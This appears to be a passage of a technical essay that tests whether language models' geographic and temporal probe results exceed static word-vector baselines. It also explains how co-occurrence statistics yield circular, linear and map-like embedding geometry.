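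Llama-2 is much better than GloVe at locating places within countries, but still weak. Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which discards any information about positions inside the country. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The variation in predictions within countries had therefore increased the overall error, probably because the probe had put some places in the wrong country.

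### Telling the baseline which place is meant

Averaged word vectors are at a disadvantage with names. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) gives the example of Fully, a town in Switzerland whose static embedding reflects the English adverb.

Barenholtz therefore also tested entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a static embedding for each identified place or person as well as for each word. The results below cover the 5,984 test places that have an entity vector.

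| Representation | R² | Median error | Within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The entity vectors match Pythia in R² and close more than half of the gap between word averages and Llama-2. However, their median error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's median error of 758 km. Because R² squares the errors, Pythia must make some very bad predictions alongside its many good ones, as one would expect if it sometimes mistakes one place for another. The entity vectors rarely get a place completely wrong, but their predictions are generally imprecise.

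There are two serious objections to this baseline. Each entity vector is already tied to a specific place, whereas Llama-2 has to work out which place a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places, and every place on the list has a well-read Wikipedia article. Barenholtz accepts both points and calls the result an existence proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance once someone has settled which place a name refers to. This seems right to me as far as R² goes, since working out which Springfield a text means is a different skill from knowing where each one is.

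Places with entity vectors are also easier for every method. Llama-2's R² falls from about 0.9 on these places to 0.7 on those without entity vectors, so every score in this table is higher than it would be if the other places were included.

### Which words carry the signal

To find out what information a probe on word vectors could use, Barenholtz measured how similar the GloVe vector of each of 15,923 common words was to the vector of every place name. He then correlated these similarities with the places' latitudes and longitudes.

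The longitude words are the easiest to interpret. The names of places farther east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", "organising" and "centred", and the names of places farther west have vectors closer to those of American universities and cities ("ucla", "purdue", "anaheim"). Southern place names are closer to "mozambican", "madagascar", "australians" and "dengue". The northern words are a puzzling mix that includes "theorem", "xerox" and "caterpillar". Similarity to a single word has a correlation of up to 0.45 with a coordinate, although none of these words is a latitude or longitude.

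Barenholtz also removed whole categories of words by deleting the directions their vectors span from every place vector and retraining the probe. Removing country names lowered R² for latitude the most, by 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched sets of random words. Removing climate words lowered it by 0.019, compared with 0.008 for matched random words. Removing words for compass directions lowered it no more than removing random words did. The baseline kept most of its score after each removal, so the geographic signal is spread over a large vocabulary.

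Some information about a place's location is in its name. About a quarter of Gurnee and Tegmark's place names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", which they moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained probes only on counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name. For world and US places, spelling accounted for half to two-thirds of the published R², which works out to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Averaged word vectors score in about the same range, so much of what they contribute may be just the language or region that a name reveals. The language models still achieved 63 to 77% of the improvement possible over spelling. For New York City, the scores were too low to tell whether they reflected a map of the city or cues in the names.

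### What is left inside countries

The best evidence that Llama-2 has something the word vectors lack comes from removing country information from its activations. Barenholtz gave each place a code with a 1 for its country and a 0 for every other country, predicted the activations from this code, and subtracted the predictions. This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the variance in the activations and reduced the probe's R² to at most 0.01.

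A new probe trained on the remainder still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. The increase makes sense because about 96% of the variance in the coordinates lies between countries, so an ordinary probe reduces its error most by placing countries correctly. When that is impossible, training favors information that orders places within countries.

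Barenholtz then removed everything the static vectors could still predict beyond country membership, and the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing an equal share of the variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The static vectors therefore share some of this finer structure, but most of it remained after the removal.

The remaining structure is small in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.46 corresponds to about 21% of the variance in latitude within countries, and within-country variance is only 4% of the total. The structure may also come from features for states and provinces rather than a map, since such features would order places within a country as country features order them within a continent. Removing state and province labels too, or using entity vectors for the subtraction, would be a harder test.

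Newer models have much more detailed information at this scale. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille trained linear probes on 100 of the 1,000 largest municipalities in mainland France and tested them on the other 900. Accuracy generally improved with model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When they asked the models directly for coordinates, the best one, Mistral-Small-24B, was off by 87 km on average. Some other models left the minus sign off the longitudes of towns in Brittany, which put the towns on the wrong side of the Greenwich meridian. The study has no static word-vector baseline, and a spelling baseline could exploit regional differences in French place names.

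### Holding out continents

Barenholtz also made the group holdout harder by holding out each of the five main continents in turn and training on the other four. Every representation failed, with pooled R² for latitude and longitude of −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. With the Americas held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was 152°. It did better on some measures, such as latitude for Asia, where its median error was 6.5°, compared with 12° for GloVe.

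This result need not contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's partial success with countries, because the two tests use different holdouts and scores. A probe trained without France is still trained on Belgium, Spain and Switzerland, and any feature that France shares with them will pull the predictions for French places toward western Europe. Holding out all of Europe removes those neighbors. Proximity error also rewards predictions in roughly the right region, while R² requires the right coordinates. Features that encode membership in regions at several levels, from provinces to continents, would produce both results. Testing static vectors with countries held out would show how much of the partial success requires a language model, but Barenholtz held out only continents.

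The probe's failure on the continent left out of its training counts against the simplest version of the map claim, in which latitude and longitude are each a single direction in the activations, the same everywhere on Earth. If that were true, a probe trained on four continents should work on the fifth.

Longitude runs in a circle, so a model could represent positions on a globe without a straight axis for longitude. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) trained a probe to predict three-dimensional positions on a globe, and a commenter replied that simple associations between nearby place names would probably give something similar. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) found that an embedding model from Google ordered cities from Tokyo eastward to Manhattan well, with a correlation of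 0.93, even though the route crosses the line where longitude jumps from 180° to −180°. But each input included the country's name, so country associations may have been enough to produce this order. The circularity of longitude also cannot explain why Llama-2 failed on latitude as well.

Gurnee and Tegmark's own conjecture fits the evidence better. They suspected that the model uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh", in which each place is a mixture of the nearest reference points at several scales. A linear probe would also fail on a held-out continent if the model used such a mesh, because the probe would never learn where that continent's reference points belong. Holding out a continent therefore doesn't distinguish a mesh from a hierarchy of labels. The two should differ for places that lie between reference points, since a mesh should put a town near a border partway between its neighbors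 on either side.

### Larger and newer models

Llama-2-7B was the largest model in Barenholtz's rerun, but the strongest claims are about larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for Llama-2-70B are only 0.03 higher than for the 7B model and still below the country oracle, but nobody has published within-country correlations or continent-holdout results for the 70B model alongside a static baseline.

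Godey and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on many families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and BERT. Accuracy rose steadily with size, and even tiny models produced recognizable maps. Larger models have longer activations, which might help the probe, but doubling the length by repeating the same numbers slightly lowered the scores. The probes did somewhat better on countries whose names occur more often in the training text, and the errors became more uneven across countries as models grew. Larger models would improve in this way whether they stored more associations or a more complete map.

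Most tests of newer models use their answers instead of their activations. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about coordinates, without tools. They identified countries well but cities poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at naming the city at a given point, and it was right only 23% of the time. Wrong answers were often a more famous city in the correct country or region, which resembles the coarse sorting in Llama-2's activations. These are no longer the strongest models, and naming an obscure town from its coordinates is harder than placing a town from its name.

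Language models have even less information about places within cities. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates, and compared the answers with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before any extra training, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than descriptions drawn at random from the training set, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. After training on listings from some parts of each city, models that received coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions of places they had seen, but models that received a continuous encoding of location did better in areas left out of the training.

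Asking a model directly about coordinates avoids the problem of a probe that supplies the geometry. The LessWrong post *how does a blind model see the earth* (2025) asked dozens of models whether points on a global grid were land or water, and mapped the answers. The smallest model answered "land" everywhere. Somewhat larger ones produced smooth blobs roughly where the continents are, and the best, such as GPT-4.1, produced recognizable coastlines. The author argues that memorized locations would have produced spikes of land around well-known cities instead of blobs. Commenters pointed out that the training text contains many coordinates, and that a model could produce smooth shapes by answering according to the nearest ones it has learned. That would still require the model to treat nearby coordinates as nearby, which goes beyond associating a name with the words around it.

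## Dates of historical figures and events

Gurnee and Tegmark made the same claim about time as about space, using three more datasets and the same kind of linear probe. The probe predicts a historical figure's year of death from their name, the release date of a song, film or book from its title and creator ("Stephen King's It"), and the publication date of a *New York Times* headline. The last two columns give R².

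| Dataset | Items | Period | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 1000 BC – AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Artworks | 31,321 | 1950–2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 2010–2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes changed the scores for the largest model by less than 0.01.

### Dating people from the words around them

Word statistics can also put people in chronological order. In *Time after Time in Words*, Louwerse, Raisig and colleagues (2015) applied the method used for the early city maps to the names of political leaders, but placed them along a line instead of on a plane. For 37 surnames of US presidents, the order from LSA correlated at 0.78 with the true order, compared with 0.37 for the order from direct counts of names appearing close together. For eight Soviet leaders, the correlation was about 0.75 with both methods.

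Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, removed dates and numbers from Wikipedia biographies and predicted the midpoint of each person's life from word frequencies alone. They divided history into ten-year slices, pooled the biographies of everyone alive in each slice, and assigned each new biography to the slice whose word frequencies fitted it best. The median error was 22.5 years, compared with 38.5 for always answering 1915, which does fairly well because most people in Wikipedia lived recently.

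Averaged name vectors give a probe far less information about a particular person, since the vector for "Carl" reflects every Carl in the corpus. Barenholtz reran the death-year probe with static vectors, as he did for places, and found an R² of 0.42 for word2vec, 0.50 for GloVe and 0.57 for fastText. Averaging Llama-2-7B's own input vectors over the name gave 0.52, so most of the model's advantage again comes from its layers.

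Entity vectors, which are already tied to the right person, nearly close the gap. The table covers the 4,707 test figures that have one.

| Representation | R² | Median error | Within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.54 | 175 years | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.65 | 150 years | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.80 | 109 years | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.74 | 124 years | 0.10 |
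| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 84 years | 0.12 |

The difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama-2 is too small to be reliable (the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 0.05). Llama-2 has the lower median error, so some very bad predictions must be lowering its R², much as they did for Pythia with places. The objections to the entity vectors in the place comparison apply here too. The vectors also exist for only 63% of the figures, and the dates of the rest are harder for every method to predict.

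### What R² measures over three thousand years

An R² of 0.8 sounds precise, but on this list it isn't. Barenholtz found that 99.6% of the variance in death years lies between centuries, which is easy to check. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their variance is the square of its length divided by 12. That variance should make up the remaining 0.4% of the total:

$$\frac{100^2}{12} \approx 833, \qquad \frac{833}{0.004} \approx 208{,}000, \qquad \sqrt{208{,}000} \approx 456$$

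The implied standard deviation of 456 years agrees well with Barenholtz's reported values of 482 years for figures with an entity vector and 396 for those without.

A predictor given only each person's century therefore has an R² of about 1.00, although half of its answers are off by more than 25 years. A predictor that misses every death by exactly 100 years scores 1 − 10,000/208,000, or 0.95. One given only the era in which each person died (before 500, from 500 to 1400, or later) scores 0.80, which equals the entity vectors' score and is slightly above the 0.78 that Llama-2-7B reached in Barenholtz's rerun on the full comparison.

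None of the representations orders people well within a century. On the full comparison, the highest within-century correlation is Llama-2's 0.12, which corresponds to little more than 1% of the variance. It is tempting to conclude that the activations contain century labels and nothing finer, but errors this large would produce a low correlation even if the model had a continuous timeline. Suppose a well-calibrated probe reads positions on such a timeline with random errors that are equally large in every period. The expected within-century correlation is then approximately

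$$r \approx \sqrt{0.004 \times \frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

For word2vec, GloVe, Pythia and Llama-2-7B, whose R² values are 0.42, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.78, the formula predicts within-century correlations of 0.05, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.12. Barenholtz measured 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.12. These correlations therefore add almost no information beyond R². They don't show whether Llama-2 has a timeline, because the static vectors fit the formula about equally well. Overlapping associations with reigns, wars and artistic movements could act as a noisy timeline in both Llama-2 and the static vectors.

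Barenholtz also removed century membership from the activations, which took out under 4% of their variance but reduced the probe's R² to 0.00. A new probe trained on what remained of Llama-2's activations ordered people within centuries with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation fell to 0.03 when he also removed what the static vectors could predict beyond century membership, but stayed at 0.13 when he instead removed an equal share of the variance at random. For places, most of the finer structure survived the removal of what the static vectors could predict. The within-century signal for people was very weak even before that removal, and training a probe only on people who died in the same century would be a more sensitive test.

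### Holding out periods

Llama-2 and Pythia do have an advantage when the probe has to date people from a period missing from its training data. Barenholtz divided the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of roughly equal size and held out each in turn. The table gives the median error in years for each block, then the R² over all five.

| Held-out deaths | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | word2vec | GloVe |
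|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC – AD 1150 | 509 | 538 | 647 | 644 |
| 1151–1385 | 133 | 191 | 204 | 174 |
| 1386–1599 | 108 | 137 | 138 | 156 |
| 1600–1814 | 97 | 133 | 210 | 183 |
| 1815–2021 | 337 | 328 | 413 | 398 |
| Pooled R² | 0.19 | 0.11 | −0.16 | −0.11 |

The entity vectors did worst, with a pooled R² of −0.27. They cover fewer people, so the comparison is not exact, but they matched Llama-2 on a random split and fell far behind it here. This is the best evidence in the death-year results that Llama-2 has something the static vectors lack. It might be a timeline shared by different periods, or it might be a memory of written dates, because the digits of years follow the same pattern in every century.

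The advantage is small in absolute terms. An R² of 0.19 still leaves a root-mean-square error 90% as large as that of guessing the mean. The first and last blocks also require the probe to extrapolate beyond its training dates, which it does badly. For people who died after 1814, Llama-2's median error is 337 years, so the probe typically places someone who died around 1918 near 1580. Always answering 1814, the last year in the training data, would have been off by only about a century.

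Gurnee and Tegmark's holdout looks far more successful. When they held out one century at a time, the average proximity error for the 70-billion-parameter model rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. The two results are compatible because the holdouts differ so much in size. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people per decade, so a century contains at most 3,500, less than a tenth of the list. Each of Barenholtz's blocks contains about a fifth and spans more than 200 years, and the earliest spans over 2,000. A probe trained without the eighteenth century is still trained on people who died in 1699 and 1801, and many of the words and events associated with them also apply to people who died in between. Proximity error also penalizes mistakes about antiquity only lightly, because a prediction there can be off by centuries without many other people's predictions falling closer to the target.

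The century holdout rules out the possibility that the representations contain only a separate label for each century, because the probe would fail on a century missing from its training data, as it did on Cordia in the invented example of country labels. The representations could still contain labels that span several centuries, or a timeline. Static vectors might also pass this easier test, but all of Barenholtz's holdouts are longer than a century.

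### Artworks and headlines

Barenholtz's rerun omits the artworks and the headlines, so Gurnee and Tegmark's highest temporal score, an R² of 0.885 for the artworks, has no static baseline. Baselines for these two datasets would be especially informative because knowing the century is not enough to reach the published scores. The headlines all come from one century, so knowing it does not help to date them, and if the artworks were spread evenly over 1950–2020, the century alone would give an R² of only about 0.6. If dates are spread evenly, the artworks' score corresponds to a typical error of about 7 years, and the headlines' R² of 0.746 corresponds to about a year and a half.

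For artworks, the baseline could average the vectors of the words in the title and the creator's name. It might do well, because performers from the same decade tend to appear near similar words. Gurnee and Tegmark put all of a creator's works on the same side of the training/test split, which stops the probe from memorizing individual careers but does not remove this similarity. When they also held out whole types of work, such as books, the largest model's proximity error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. They suspect the probe's dates for the missing type were shifted, because the types are unevenly distributed over time and the probe still ordered the works well.

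Headlines need a different baseline because they are sentences. One of Gurnee and Tegmark's examples is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". The words "Socially Distanced" make the year easy to guess, but the headline ends with "Hajj", which could come from any year. The activation at the last token can include information from everything before it, so comparing it with the static vector for "Hajj" would be unfair. Probing a period added after the headline improved the score noticeably, which also suggests that the model combines information from the whole sentence. A fair baseline would average the vectors of all the words, or train a simple classifier on word counts. The averaged vectors would need to be trained on recent text, since the standard GloVe vectors date from 2014.

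Research on dating documents suggests that such a baseline would score far above chance. The survey *It's High Time* (2025) traces methods for the task back to at least 2006. In *Text2Time*, Gunasekaran, Babrich and colleagues (2023) used naive Bayes, a classifier based on word counts, to assign *New York Times* articles to one of six decades. It was right 63% of the time, and 61% after they removed years from the text. A version of BERT trained for the task reached 82%. In *Dating Documents using Graph Convolution Networks* (2019), a classifier that used an article's words and time expressions picked the correct publication year out of ten 50.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% for the paper's best neural network. Articles are much longer than headlines, so a baseline for headlines would presumably score lower.

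### Speeches and daily news

Feuerstein and colleagues looked for a representation of time in embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Using the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, they built a time axis by adding up the vector differences within the three pairs of speeches furthest apart in time. They then ranked the speeches by how closely their vectors pointed along this axis. The ranking put about 90% of all pairs of speeches in chronological order with a model from Voyage AI, and about 80% with an older OpenAI model.

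They repeated the experiment on news from May 2020 to October 2025, averaging each day's articles into one vector. An axis built from randomly chosen days worked well when they put the earlier days at one end and the later days at the other, and much worse when they assigned the days to the ends at random. This control shows that the ordering is not noise, but it doesn't test the co-occurrence null, because news from 2020 and 2025 uses different words and the study has no baseline of static vectors or word counts.

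The axis also failed to extrapolate to dates outside the period used to build it. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that it reflects changing topics within a period instead of a universal sense of time. This conclusion is close to what the null hypothesis predicts. In preliminary tests, some of the ordering remained after they masked years, events and people's names, but the rest of the vocabulary could still account for it.

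### Changing the year a model gives

Static baselines cannot show whether a model uses the dates that a probe finds. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this with one neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model prompts ending in "was written in 19" for a famous song, film and book. Fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade in all three cases.

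In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and looked for directions in its activations that predicted its answers, whether or not the answers were correct. They then pushed the activations for 100 other people along such a direction. The further they pushed, the later the year the model tended to give, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. For the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, pushing along one direction moved the model's answer in jumps from 1880 to 2012.

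This is evidence that the model uses the information, though it doesn't show that the information goes beyond word associations. Heinzerling and Inui describe such representations as products of patterns in the training text. The directions are also not specific to birth years. Pushing along the birth-year direction changed the death years the model gave, with a correlation of 0.68, which could be reasonable because people born later usually die later. But in Llama-2-7B, pushing along the direction for one property, such as birth year or population, affected answers about other properties (0.53 on average) almost as strongly as answers about the property itself (0.65). Heinzerling and Inui suggest that properties in the smaller model may share a general scale from small to large numbers, which the model converts into a year, a height or a population depending on the question.

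## How co-occurrence statistics produce circles, timelines and maps

Probes on static word vectors recover a fair amount of geography and history, but probe scores do not show how counts of neighboring words produce a map or a timeline. The months of the year are the easiest case. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, an open language model, the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, with December next to January. Karkada and colleagues derived the same circle from co-occurrence statistics and extended the derivation to years and US states.

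### The table behind the vectors

Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec approximates a PMI table, but this left open which patterns in the table survive when training squeezes each word into a few hundred numbers. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered the question for a close copy of word2vec with a simplified training objective. They proved that its vectors compress a slightly different table:

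$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and $P_iP_j$ is the probability expected by chance. For a pair that occurs together 1.5 times as often as chance, $M^\star$ is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41. The two measures differ much more at the extremes. "Oslo" and "fjord", at 100 times the chance rate in the earlier example, have a PMI of 4.6 but an $M^\star$ of 1.96, and a pair that never occurs together has a PMI of minus infinity but an $M^\star$ of −2. These smaller extremes make $M^\star$ easier to compress, because a least-squares fit to PMI wastes much of its capacity on rare pairs.

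The compression works through eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ assigns one number to every word, chosen so that multiplying the list by the matrix only rescales it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, which measures how strong the pattern is. If $\phi_\mu(i)$ is the number that the μ-th strongest pattern assigns to word *i*, and $\lambda_\mu$ is its eigenvalue, then the μ-th entry of the word's vector is

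$$W_{i\mu} = \phi_\mu(i)\,\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}$$

up to a rotation of all the vectors together, which changes no distances. A vector of 300 numbers keeps the 300 strongest patterns, and training picks them up roughly in order of strength. The proof requires a particular weighting of word pairs that plays down frequent ones, much as word2vec does in practice. On 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified method learned patterns very similar to word2vec's and did about as well on standard tests.

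### Twelve months in a circle

Suppose the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the gap between them. The entry in $M^\star$ for January and February is then the same as the entry for June and July, or for December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount doesn't change the entry. This symmetry makes the 12-by-12 table of months circulant, which means each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moving to the front.

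The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and give month *m* the value cos(2π*km*/12), a wave with *k* peaks a year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve, in which the weight *C*(*d*) depends only on the gap *d*:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(m+d)}{12} \;=\; \underbrace{\left[\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\right]}_{\lambda_k}\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12}$$

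The sine terms cancel because a month three months ahead has the same weight as one three months behind. The wave comes out unchanged apart from the factor in brackets, which is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, so the two form a pair and give each month two coordinates:

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}\;\left(\cos\frac{2\pi km}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi km}{12}\right)$$

For *k* = 1, these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle.

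Symmetry alone doesn't make this circle stand out. If every two different months co-occurred equally often, all the waves would have the same eigenvalue and no circle would dominate. The yearly wave comes first when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the gap. Take *C* = exp(−gap/3), counting the gap the shorter way around the year. It falls from 1 for a month with itself to 0.72 for neighbors and 0.14 for months half a year apart. For the yearly wave this gives

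$$\lambda_1 = 1 + 2\,(0.717\cdot 0.866 + 0.513\cdot 0.5 - 0.264\cdot 0.5 - 0.189\cdot 0.866) - 0.135 = 2.03$$

The table gives each wave's eigenvalue and its share of the variance among the month vectors. It omits the constant pattern (*k* = 0), which shifts all the months equally and so disappears when we subtract their average.

| Peaks per year | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.03 | 60% |
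| 2 | 0.53 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 6 (no sine partner) | 0.14 | 2% |

A flat plot of the two strongest components therefore shows the yearly circle. A third component adds a wave with two peaks a year, which raises the circle at two opposite points and lowers it in between. This bends the circle into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringle, which researchers have also seen in language models.

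Real month statistics come close to these assumptions. Karkada and colleagues found that in English Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls almost exactly exponentially with the gap between two months, except for a month's co-occurrence with itself. That exception shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the analysis on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. Replacing each pair's co-occurrence with the average for its gap preserved 87% of the variance. The month vectors matched their predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. Successive months were typically 31° apart on the yearly circle, compared with 30° if they were evenly spaced.

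### Timelines and maps

Historical years have two ends, so their waves do not close into loops. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an exponential falloff. The slowest wave rises over most of the period, and the next is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch. With the years rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and σ as the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of *e*, a wave of frequency *k* has amplitude

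$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

Faster waves are therefore smaller, and they appear as ripples on the arch. The Wikipedia vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. The many articles about those wars place the war years in unusual contexts, so their co-occurrence with other years doesn't depend only on the gap between them.

US states are spread unevenly over two dimensions, so there is no exact formula for the eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues instead built an artificial table in which the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between their centers, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, so neighboring states have similar values. The strongest patterns in real word vectors look much the same.

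A linear probe can read a position from these waves by adding them up with suitable weights, just as a Fourier series builds a straight line out of sines. Each faster wave makes the line straighter. If *r* is the number of components and *D* the number of dimensions, the squared error relative to guessing the mean falls at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^2(r) \sim r^{-1/D}$$

Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. In the one-dimensional case, the exact sum behind the bound gives an R² of 0.61 with one sine–cosine pair, 0.89 with five and 0.94 with ten. A few broad patterns can therefore produce a high R².

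The proof assumes a line that wraps around like the calendar, and it applies to the items used to fit the probe. Karkada and colleagues checked the result on Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 years and tested them on 60 others. The error on the fitted years fell at the predicted rate. Without a penalty on large weights, the error on the test years spiked when the number of components reached 60, the number of training years.

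The waves also provide another possible explanation for why probes fail on held-out continents and long historical periods. A probe trained without Europe learns weights that make the waves add up to a straight line over the remaining continents, but their sum may not be straight over Europe. So a language model or a set of static vectors could fail the test even if its vectors varied smoothly over the whole globe.

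### The same shapes in language models

Karkada and colleagues looked for these shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The months formed a circle, the years formed a rippled curve, and the activations for states varied in slow waves across the map. The embedding model EmbeddingGemma showed similar waves. Some differences from the expected shapes came from how Gemma splits text into tokens. It splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations. The strongest pattern among the states separated two-token names such as "West Virginia" from the rest, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

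The resemblance supports the theory, but most of the comparison is visual. The researchers also did not retrain Gemma on text with altered statistics, which would directly test whether co-occurrence produces the circle in Gemma.

Exact translation symmetry fails for years in at least one language model. If it held, the vectors for 1990 and 1991 would be as far apart as those for 1910 and 1911. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) extracted a curve of twentieth-century years from the activations of GPT-2 small. The years were in nearly perfect order (rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were more widely spaced. Distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale, counted back from GPT-2's release in 2019, with a correlation of 0.99. Co-occurrence counts may also imply wider spacing for recent years, since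 people write so much about them, but Modell and colleagues did not compare the counts with the curve. In an OpenAI embedding model, calendar dates formed a loop, and distances along it fitted even spacing through the year well (correlation 0.97).

Their own theory complements the co-occurrence account. They assume that the similarity of two nearby vectors falls with the distance between the concepts they represent, and prove that lengths along the curve are then proportional to those distances. The theory does not explain where the similarities come from, and co-occurrence is one possible source.

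Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. Earlier researchers had reported that language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalyzed those activations and, in five of seven models, found the wave patterns expected from rotational symmetry. Co-occurrence statistics from four astronomy books, totaling 131,000 tokens, also partly recovered the objects' positions in the sky. The median cosine between an object's recovered and true positions was 0.68, an error of about 47°. This map is crude, and the researchers had chosen the books because they were star guides. The language models place the objects more accurately, which the researchers attribute to training on far more text of this kind.

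### Removing the direct co-occurrences

The derivation so far relies on months appearing near other months. To test whether this is necessary, Karkada and colleagues took the $M^\star$ table for 25,000 Wikipedia words and set every entry for two months to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the original values that the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out of the plot because of its other meaning.)

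This works only because the vectors are short. With 1,000 numbers per word, they can capture only the broad patterns in the table, and the researchers changed just 144 of its 625 million entries. Vectors long enough to fit the whole table would fit the zeros too.

Many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". "December" and "January" therefore share neighbors, which can make their vectors similar, as with "Oslo" and "Bergen".

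A much smaller experiment supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again set the entries between months to zero, and still recovered the circle. With the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead, the months came out in the wrong order. They had chosen the seasonal words for their strong links to the months, so ten typical words would not do as well. Adding randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly, which suggests that the seasonal signal is spread widely across the vocabulary.

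### A hidden season

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a latent-variable model, in which a quantity that the text need not mention influences many words at once. Here the quantity is the time of year, *t*. Each word *i* has a favorite time $t_i$ and a probability of appearing that rises and falls around it:

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

The function *g* is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. Once the time of year is fixed, words appear independently of each other. Averaging over a year of length *T* gives

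$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)], \qquad K(\Delta) = \frac1T\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du$$

The PMI of two words is then ln(1 + *K*), which depends only on the gap between their favorite times. The symmetry that the earlier derivation assumed now follows from the shared season. (The season is a feature of the world, so whether this explanation competes with a world model at all is a separate question.)

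For example, let *g*(*u*) = 0.8 cos(2π*u*/*T*), so that a word is 80% more common than usual at its peak and 80% less common half a year later. The integral gives *K*(Δ) = 0.32 cos(2πΔ/*T*). Two words that both peak in midwinter therefore occur together 32% more often than they would by chance, and a word that peaks in midwinter occurs with one that peaks in midsummer 32% less often, although only the season connects them.

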